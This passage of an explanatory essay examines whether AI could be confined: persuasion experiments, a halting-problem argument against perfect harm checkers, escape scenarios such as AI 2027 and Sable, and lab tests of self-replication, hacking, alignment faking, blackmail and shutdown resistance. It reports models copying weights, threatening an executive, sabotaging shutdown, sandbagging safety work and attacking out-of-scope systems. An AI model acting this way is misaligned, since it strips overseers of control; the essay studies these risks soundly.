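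It is also unclear how well a human playing the AI stands in for a real one. If a person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, a much cleverer machine presumably could too, and Yudkowsky's two losses do not show that such a machine would fail. But the gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a man and that nobody would be hurt if they gave in. A guard who believed that a mistake might kill people would have a much stronger reason to refuse. On the other hand, a real machine might have something valuable to offer, such as a cure for a disease, which Yudkowsky could only pretend to have.

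Some advocates of confinement had said that nothing anyone could say would change their minds, and a single sincere release in the games is enough to refute that claim for the person who gave it. But a developer designing a box needs to know how often a release would happen under the arrangements the developer plans to use, and a single release doesn't show that.

### Prisoners and institutions

Real prisoners presumably ask to be let out all the time, but very few get out by asking. Arenamontanus, crediting a colleague, raised this counterexample in *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum. A prison guard belongs to a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyal staff, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person.

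Yudkowsky's rules exclude all of this. His gatekeeper alone controls the release, has the recognised authority to order it, and may not consult friends or insist on a committee. He suggested that other people try a variation with committees. Byzantine Laser went further and proposed giving control of the outside connections to staff who have little or no contact with the AI. Another contributor pointed out that prison therapists talk to inmates every day without holding the keys to their cells.

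If a release required three people to agree, and each had an independent 60 percent chance of giving in, all three would give in about 22 percent of the time. Given the range from Yudkowsky's games, that figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 86 percent. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues talk to each other and an argument that convinces one may convince the rest.

The comparison with prisons has limits. Prisoners are on average no cleverer than their guards, yet some escape. A prison also doesn't need its inmates to produce anything, whereas a company that confines an AI wants to use its answers. Arenamontanus similarly noted that people could in effect free a machine by acting on what it told them, without ever voting to release it.

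An institution that resisted all of a confined AI's arguments might still release it for other reasons. A company might connect its AI to the internet because customers want it or because a competitor has done so, which is the sort of competitive reason Vinge gave.

### What experiments on persuasion have measured

Better evidence on how persuasive machines are came in 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AI was one of six models from four companies. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the effects below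 are in points above that group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI and study their own earlier conversations, but this did not reliably make them more persuasive. None of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

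In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These data are much better than those from five secret games, but they describe a different situation. The participants had no duty to hold their position and lost nothing by changing their minds. An average shift of 13 points could move somebody from 40 to 53 on the scale, from mild opposition to mild support, but would leave a guard who started near zero still firmly opposed. Giving away part of a small bonus is also a much less serious act than breaking a rule that protects other people. A gatekeeper would know that the other party was a machine that might be trying to get out.

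The participants who began by opposing the proposal were closer to the gatekeeper's position. After talking to an AI, 48 percent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. But these participants were members of the public with an opinion about policy, and most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. The study does not show what a model could do in weeks of daily contact with the same member of staff.

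The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be reassuring in an election campaign, but it matters less for a gatekeeper, who needs to stay persuaded only long enough to let the AI out.

The most useful finding for anyone designing a box is that a slow, narrow channel reduces a machine's influence, as supporters of confinement would expect. When the researchers limited some of the AI models to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, to match the debaters' messages, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. But a guard who imposed these limits would still be dealing with something as persuasive as a champion debater. The tests also used models from 2025 and 2026, so they cannot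 show whether the same limits would hold back the kind of mind Vinge imagined.

### A proof from the halting problem

Developers could replace human gatekeepers with a program that checks everything the AI proposes to run, blocks whatever would harm people, and allows the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program can do this perfectly. Their proof uses a result Turing published in 1936 about whether programs stop.

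Some programs stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single method that can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. Turing showed that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction is wrong, so a perfect halting checker cannot exist.

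Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm checker, which can tell whether any given program will harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, sealed off so that it cannot affect anything outside.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program harms people if *T* stops, because it then reaches the second step, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever. Running the harm checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since this would work for every program and input, the harm checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

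To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. It follows that no method can contain every such machine, if containing a machine means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of this reasoning to a 1953 proof by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. Rice showed that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves in a given way, such as testing whether its input is a prime number.

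The American computer scientist Fred Cohen had published a similar result about viruses in *Computer Viruses* (1984). If a perfect virus detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. The detector would be wrong either way. Despite this proof, companies have sold useful antivirus software, which recognises many viruses but misses others and sometimes raises false alarms. Cohen also noted that a computer that shares nothing with others cannot catch a virus from them, though most people have little use for such a computer.

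### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle in the first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). In the 2021 version, they wrote that "total containment" is impossible, but that approximate methods might work with an error rate that is very small but never zero. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, returned to the stronger claim in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, saying the researchers had shown that controlling such an AI would not be possible.

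The proof does not support that, because it rules out a test that gives the right answer about every program, and developers need to handle only the system they have built. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can see is harmless. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which has since become an example of how a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. Among very simple computing machines of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the researchers noted that even for machines with five internal states nobody had confirmed the record holder, which stops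 after 47,176,870 steps, because about 40 machines were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and confirmed the record holder. Machines with six states are much harder.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the reply that people can prove particular programs safe. Engineers do this for systems such as train scheduling, but the methods work only for restricted kinds of program and input. They think such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change, because it would have to deal with the whole world. CSER answers that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could make it easier to predict. It accepts that the consequences of a complex program may still be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a serious source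 of risk. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, so the halting problem cannot settle it.

People can also limit what a program can reach without predicting what it will do, as Ray did with Tierra. The proof does not apply to a box that lets nothing out, because confining a program this way does not require knowing whether it is harmful. Such a box still has the problem Chalmers identified, and developers have to build it without faults, which they did not always manage in 2026.

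A low error rate may not make an approximate checker safe. Being wrong about one program in a million might be good enough if programs arrived at random, but a clever machine trying to escape might look for exactly the cases the checker gets wrong. The developers would need to know how the checker performs against an opponent, and they could learn little about that from its average record.

Developers could avoid some of this danger by having the checker reject everything it cannot prove safe. A checker that blocks many harmless programs but never allows a harmful one is consistent with Turing's result. Somebody would still have to define harm precisely enough for a program to use, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume has already been done. A machine that looked for mathematical proofs could work under such a checker with little trouble, because another program can verify each proof. But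 a machine that answered a company's email could hardly send a message, because nobody can prove what a reader will do with it.

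## Escape scenarios written by AI researchers, and what a story can prove

Arguments about confining AI don't describe how an escape might unfold from week to week, so some of the people who make them have written stories about it. Planners in other fields also use stories, which are known as scenarios. According to the American Alliance of Museums, large companies commission them, and the oil company Shell has used them for 40 years.

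Planners disagree about what a scenario is for. FoAM's *Scenario Building*, a guide to the method, treats building a scenario as a way for a team to learn, and warns that the finished story is of little use to outsiders. People who write AI scenarios usually want outsiders to read them, and some also want to predict the future accurately.

### Gwern's story of an overnight escape

An early example is *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. A researcher starts a training run and goes out to the bars. Overnight the program, HQU, becomes far more capable by luck. It realises that its reward is a number on a computer, which it might be able to change. It has read an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can seize power. HQU begins to suspect that it is Clippy, and calculates that acting like Clippy would bring an enormous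 reward.

HQU leaves its developer's machines to get reward. The company trains it on live websites, which lets it break into a badly written one and copy its weights to that site's server. It then exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency to raise several hundred million dollars and rents processors with the money, using stolen credentials and faked video calls to pass identity checks. The novels and films leave out these steps.

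The weights come to 50 terabytes. Sending them would take about 4.6 days at 1 gigabit a second or 67 minutes at 100 gigabits a second, and HQU finishes before the researcher gets to work. The plot therefore needs a very fast connection at both ends and alarms that a transfer of that size doesn't set off.

The story also depends on one model pulling far ahead of all the others without anybody noticing. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, an online discussion of the story, one commenter found it somewhat implausible that a single engineer would train such a model in a world without many specialised models. If other companies had models as capable as HQU, they could use them to find and repair the same flaws first.

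### *AI 2027*: an AI with no need to leave

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes an AI that takes over the world while staying on its developer's computers. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, and thought concrete detail would raise questions that vague claims hide and let people check later who had been right.

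In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI agents to speed up its own research, so each agent helps build the next. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Its weights get out a month later, but only because Chinese spies steal them. The spies take about 4 percent of them from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours.

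Agent-4 arrives in September. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Individual copies are switched off all the time and do not mind, but the hundreds of thousands of copies working together try to preserve the group.

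Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it has more to gain by staying. OpenBrain is relying on it to design its successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4. The plan almost fails when an older model discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves some of its safety research, as if Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to continue.

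Agent-5 then gains power through office politics and lobbying. By the end of 2027 it might manage an open coup, but people could still shut it down, so it waits. In 2028 it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers. It makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI that replaces both of them kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

This is escape in two of the senses that do not involve copying, because Agent-4 acts outside its permitted scope and its successors become impossible to stop. A company that guarded only against its weights leaving the company might have caught the spies, but not Agent-4. AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, thinks the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

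The story in "AI 2027" depends on OpenBrain losing the ability to read its models' reasoning. In March 2027 the company lets them reason in long lists of numbers, because this works better than having them write their thoughts in words. The authors accept that if AI systems were still reasoning mostly in honest English at that stage, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. The outcome also depends on the committee's vote. In a second ending, which branches off at the same meeting, people stay in control.

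### How the predictions have done

In February 2026 the group published *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario's first year with what happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
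| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the measurable predictions came true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and the authors judged most of the others to be on pace. The 65 percent is an average by category, which the authors used because nearly half the predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent. The length of programming task that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the chart they had published, which contained an error.

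If progress had continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later in 2026, AI Futures Project looked at the predictions again and estimated that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

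The authors graded their own predictions, but they published their reasoning and reported misses as well as hits. The results are a good reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress seriously. They are much weaker evidence about escape, because the predictions for 2025 were mostly about computing power, test scores and money, and Agent-4's deception is set two years later. A reader commenting on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

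The detail in *AI 2027* also encouraged a sceptic to make rival predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. The first prediction should be easier to judge, since people differ about what is scary.

### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI made by a fictional company, Galvanic. AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and listed its changes, with quotations from the original, in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

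Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. By the book's estimate, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as many words as Sable does in that time. Sable develops so many ideas of its own that its reasoning turns into something like a new language, and a safeguard fails to raise the alarm. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. Because Galvanic will train the next version on Sable's successful work, Sable also fills that work with thoughts it wants its successors to have.

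Unlike Agent-4, Sable escapes. Copies of it running elsewhere break back into Galvanic and replace a smaller model's weights with ones they have chosen. Sable also builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and eventually causes a pandemic. The authors leave its final goal vague, in keeping with their view that nobody can predict what an AI will want after training. The plot requires only that Sable can get more of what it wants without Galvanic in charge.

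Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, thinks as one mind across all the processors, and reasons in numbers instead of words. The leading models lacked these abilities when the book came out. In its retelling, AI in Context replaced most of them with features closer to those of current models, and concluded that a dangerous scenario need not depend on major breakthroughs. But an AI that reasons in words leaves a record that its developer can read, so the retelling instead assumes that nobody reads and understands the record in time.

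Yudkowsky and Soares explain on their book's website how they shaped the plot. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they write that they didn't want readers to think Sable succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. This makes the story fairer, but they still chose Galvanic's safeguards and decided which would fail. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that they made events slow and easy to follow because a faster version would have felt less plausible, although they think reality might well move faster. They adjusted the plot to suit what readers would believe, which an ordinary forecaster has no reason to do.

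### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky himself made the best-known case against treating stories as evidence. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he first called this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. He explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one, because nobody would read a whole novel that didn't. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hero who enters an alien spacecraft with a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20 percent chance of carrying a crowbar, and a 45 percent chance of carrying a black discus. Readers tend to remember the outcome the author picked as if it were a precedent. They know that the *Terminator* films are invented, but when somebody mentions building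 a very clever AI, they respond as if doing so had already led to nuclear war.

Yudkowsky, too, caught himself arguing about a fictional character as if the character were real. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent, somebody mentioned a character in a Vinge novel who has such a link but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised what he was doing.

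Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable as evidence. They make their argument before telling the story, and Scott Alexander, reviewing the book for Astral Codex Ten, noted that they present the story as only one example of how things might go. But Yudkowsky's essay also warned that a vivid story can affect people's judgement even if they know it is fiction, and a caveat does little to prevent that.

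Bostrom described a related problem, good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the kinds of disaster that make good stories. Audiences enjoy watching heroes fight off an army of robots, but few would pay to see humanity suddenly die out. Bostrom suggested correcting for this by giving more weight to dull possibilities. He thought the correction might raise the estimate of total risk, because people have been ignoring the dull disasters. Good-story bias is therefore a reason to doubt a particular dramatic plot, but not a good reason to think the overall risk is low.

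### Ten steps and twenty routes

Adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An escape scenario can be unlikely even when a reader finds every step believable, and people often overlook this. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone.

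Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged a trade-off between detail and likelihood in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that he and his co-authors had tried to make the story as plausible as possible for the amount of detail it contained.

Defenders of scenarios reply that a story can stand for many others with the same ending. Sable breaks out and Agent-4 stays put, but people lose control in both cases. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by AI Futures Project in January 2026, starts from a different position again, a four-way race. If there were twenty independent routes to a loss of control, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be:

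1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The first calculation estimates the probability of a particular story in which every step is necessary, such as the exact events of *AI 2027*, while the second estimates the probability of an outcome that could come about in many ways. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Sable's story therefore doesn't show that AI is unlikely to escape, because it could escape in other ways. But a writer who thinks of twenty plots has not shown that each has a 5 percent chance.

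The second sum also assumes that the routes are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose that every route requires an AI with a reason to escape, that there is a 10 percent chance of such an AI, and that each route would then work half the time. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but they now succeed or fail largely together:

0.1 × (1 − 0.5²⁰) ≈ 0.10

The total has fallen from 64 percent to 10 percent, though each route's chance of success is unchanged. Twenty routes at 5 percent each could give a total anywhere from 5 percent, if they all succeed or fail together, to 100 percent, if exactly one succeeds every time.

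The first sum has a similar weakness. It is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people often estimate the steps separately and forget that success at one makes the next more likely. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each stage, Trump's chance of winning it was about 2 percent. He won, and although one result cannot prove the estimate wrong, a candidate who had survived four stages was stronger than he had looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should have been better than even. The four conditions for an escape by copying are linked in the same way.

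### "That is only science fiction"

The appearance of AI escape in science fiction doesn't show whether it could happen, though people sometimes dismiss the idea on that basis. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), 31 years before anyone built one. He also wrote about a substance that blocks gravity, in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), and nobody has ever found one. People needed physics to find out which of the two was possible.

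The defence that science fiction has often been right is just as weak, because it leaves out the predictions that were wrong. Wiener and Good, for example, argued in scientific papers that people could lose control of machines, so the idea did not come only from fiction.

The critics have a fair point about plots. A story needs conflict, which is easier to follow when a villain has a plan. Writers are likely to leave out dull cases, such as a company that slowly comes to depend on mediocre software, or an agent that breaks out by accident and then does little. Readers who know the risk mainly from scenarios may then expect a single brilliant enemy and overlook less dramatic failures.

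*AI 2027* contains an example of this pressure towards a villain. Agent-4 starts out with a jumble of conflicting drives and is not sure which of them are its real goals. The authors thought this was the more realistic picture of an AI produced by training. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and from that point the story has a villain that acts with "ruthless efficiency and strategic focus". The authors' reason for the change is that Agent-4 has learned to understand and rewrite its own mind. But a novelist would also have wanted this change, and no existing AI system can yet show whether it would happen.

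## Laboratory tests of whether AI models can and would escape

Researchers test separately whether an AI model could escape and whether it would. To test ability, they tell the model to copy itself or break into another computer, and they record how far it gets. To test inclination, they give it some other job, leave it an opportunity to misbehave, and watch what it does. Success on an ability test is not evidence that a model would try to escape without being told to.

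### One skill at a time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench* in April 2025 to test which of the steps needed for replication a model could already manage. In one task, an agent opens an account with a cloud company and passes simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that pass a simple identity check. The most direct task tests whether the agent can start copies of itself on a network of machines, and whether a copy can then do the same. The agents worked in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside companies where possible.

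The best of the seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores are the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the score reaches 50 percent when

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.067

So a model that succeeds only one time in 15 would reach that mark. An agent trying to escape might not get ten attempts, because a failed identity check could alert someone.

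A model that fails a task that tests a necessary step probably cannot replicate, but one that passes every task separately might still fail to combine the steps. Some models may have been more capable than their scores suggest, because AISI saw models refuse a task after noticing that it was simulated, or skip parts that seemed unethical.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 groups of tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in a row undetected, and the tasks were simplified versions of those actions.

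An average success rate of 60 percent can also include a much weaker step, which makes full replication less likely. Suppose replication takes four steps. A model that succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time completes all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A model that succeeds at three of the steps 77 percent of the time and at the other only 10 percent has about the same average, but completes all four less than 5 percent of the time. AISI's results were similarly uneven. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Of the four conditions for an escape by copying, the means to keep running was therefore the hardest for them to meet.

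### Copying from start to finish

Four months before *RepliBench*, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) that AI could already replicate itself. They reported that an open-weight model from Meta had produced a working copy of itself in 50 percent of trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in 90 percent.

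The task was easier than the title suggests. The researchers told the agent to replicate, gave it the tools to run commands, and kept its weights on the machine it was using. It had to copy some files and start a program, with no security measures to get past. Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that earlier replication studies gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. Both companies had also published their models' weights, so anybody could already download a copy. The Fudan study did show that a model could, without help, solve the technical problems of starting a copy, which is part of what it would need to keep running. It did not test whether a model had a reason to leave or could find a way out.

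Air and colleagues, at the American non-profit Palisade Research, required the agent to break into the target machine before copying anything to it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions. The table shows the success rates for three generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, excluding runs in which the models refused.

| Model | Released | Refused | Working copy, when it did not refuse |
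|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 56% | 33% |

The models in the table installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Qwen models copied their own weights, and the small Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse.

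Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs it attempted and moved the weights there in 32, but only 6 runs ended with a working copy. Its successor, released three months later, mostly solved the problem of getting the copy to work.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a new copy there. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

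Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and contained login details that most real websites would not expose. The researchers told the agent where to find each target and made sure the target had suitable processors. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. They expect this obstacle to shrink because capable models are getting smaller. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

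AISI has since tested models on a network with no deliberate flaw. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built a simulated network for a fictional research company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research computers in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

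This test examined whether models could break into a network, and no model moved its weights. It is still relevant to escape, since a model that can defeat a company's defences from outside may be able to defeat its own developer's from inside. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, nobody was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the result does not prove that models can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

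Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic originally treated the ability to replicate as one trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics, so the ability to replicate is no longer a reason to delay a model's release.

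### Models that face replacement or shutdown

In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, published the best-known early test of whether models would try to escape. It gave each model a goal and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. While working, the model came across notes saying that its developer planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal, and found what looked like its own weights and a server it could copy them to. The files were fake, so no model could escape, but some models sometimes copied them. OpenAI reported that its model o1 did so in 2 percent of cases.

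Telling a model to succeed "at all costs" almost invites it to break rules. Apollo replied that some models also schemed in some of its tests without the phrase, though less often. Even a low rate is important if a company runs a model millions of times. But the scenario supplied the goal, the threat and the opportunity together, which ordinary work seldom does.

The same month, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research published an experiment in which the model's motive to escape came from its earlier training. Claude 3 Opus had learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained it further on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with such requests, then gave it a chance to copy its weights elsewhere. Air and colleagues report that it did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

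This result is the closest any of these studies comes to Bostrom's argument that an agent will try to keep its goal. The low rate in the control condition suggests that the opportunity alone was not enough to prompt the behavior. The result also counts against the view that only malicious models would try to escape, because this model was protecting a habit its developer had wanted it to have. The researchers still had to supply the documents and the opportunity.

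In June 2025 Anthropic tested how 16 models from several companies would respond to being replaced if they could not escape. Each model managed the email of a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. The result is relevant to the failure of recall because blackmail is a way to stop people from switching a model off. Anthropic admitted that the scenario was artificial. The scenario left few other ways to prevent the replacement and presented a useful secret alongside the threat, as a thriller would, so the models may have been following a pattern learned from thrillers in their training data.

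In Palisade's shutdown test from the same year, models solved simple maths problems until a message warned that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown mattered more. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models and found that some still interfered with the shutdown. The dispute resembles the earlier calculation, in which an agent that counted only finished work disabled its switch, but a large enough penalty for disobedience prevented this. Confusion would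 be a less sinister explanation than a wish to survive, but in either case the operator would be unable to turn the machine off.

In some later tests, the instructions don't mention the model's survival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to keep a computer service running as demand changes, while an automatic process keeps closing parts of the service to save resources. The service runs on the agent's own model, so the agent can keep up with demand by making copies of itself. Air and colleagues summarise an earlier study with this kind of pressure, in which more than half of the models tried to replicate. But adding copies is an ordinary part of running a busy service, and it becomes worrying only if the agent exceeds limits that people have set.

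By the end of 2025, AISI had not seen any model try to replicate itself without being prompted to. Until then, the evidence that models might have a reason to escape came from scenarios that researchers had designed to give them one.

### What the models of 2026 do

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers have since concentrated on whether models stay within the limits of a task, a broader question than whether they copy themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several new tests, without the extra safeguards the models have in normal use. AISI ran its own test before Astra's release and got the opposite ranking.

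| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or a refusal of access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completed an attack on simulated software outside its task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

For the test with planted targets, OpenAI chose extremely hard hacking problems, like those its agents had been working on in July. It hid a copy of the answer in the equipment around each problem, where a model could reach it only by attacking something it wasn't supposed to attack. Astra never did this. It solved 1.3 percent of the problems honestly and failed the rest.

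OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Even on the same kind of problem, a test can only rule out rates high enough for it to detect. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 600 cases in 100,000 runs.

Greenblatt, who also helped investigate the July incident, found the fall from a high rate to almost zero discouraging, according to the newsletter Transformer. To him it suggested "whack-a-mole", in which OpenAI suppressed particular behaviours but left the drives behind them in place. OpenAI says that it did not build training exercises to resemble this test, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also wrote the test about warnings after Astra's training was complete. Good results on unfamiliar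 tests are some evidence that Astra learned a general lesson.

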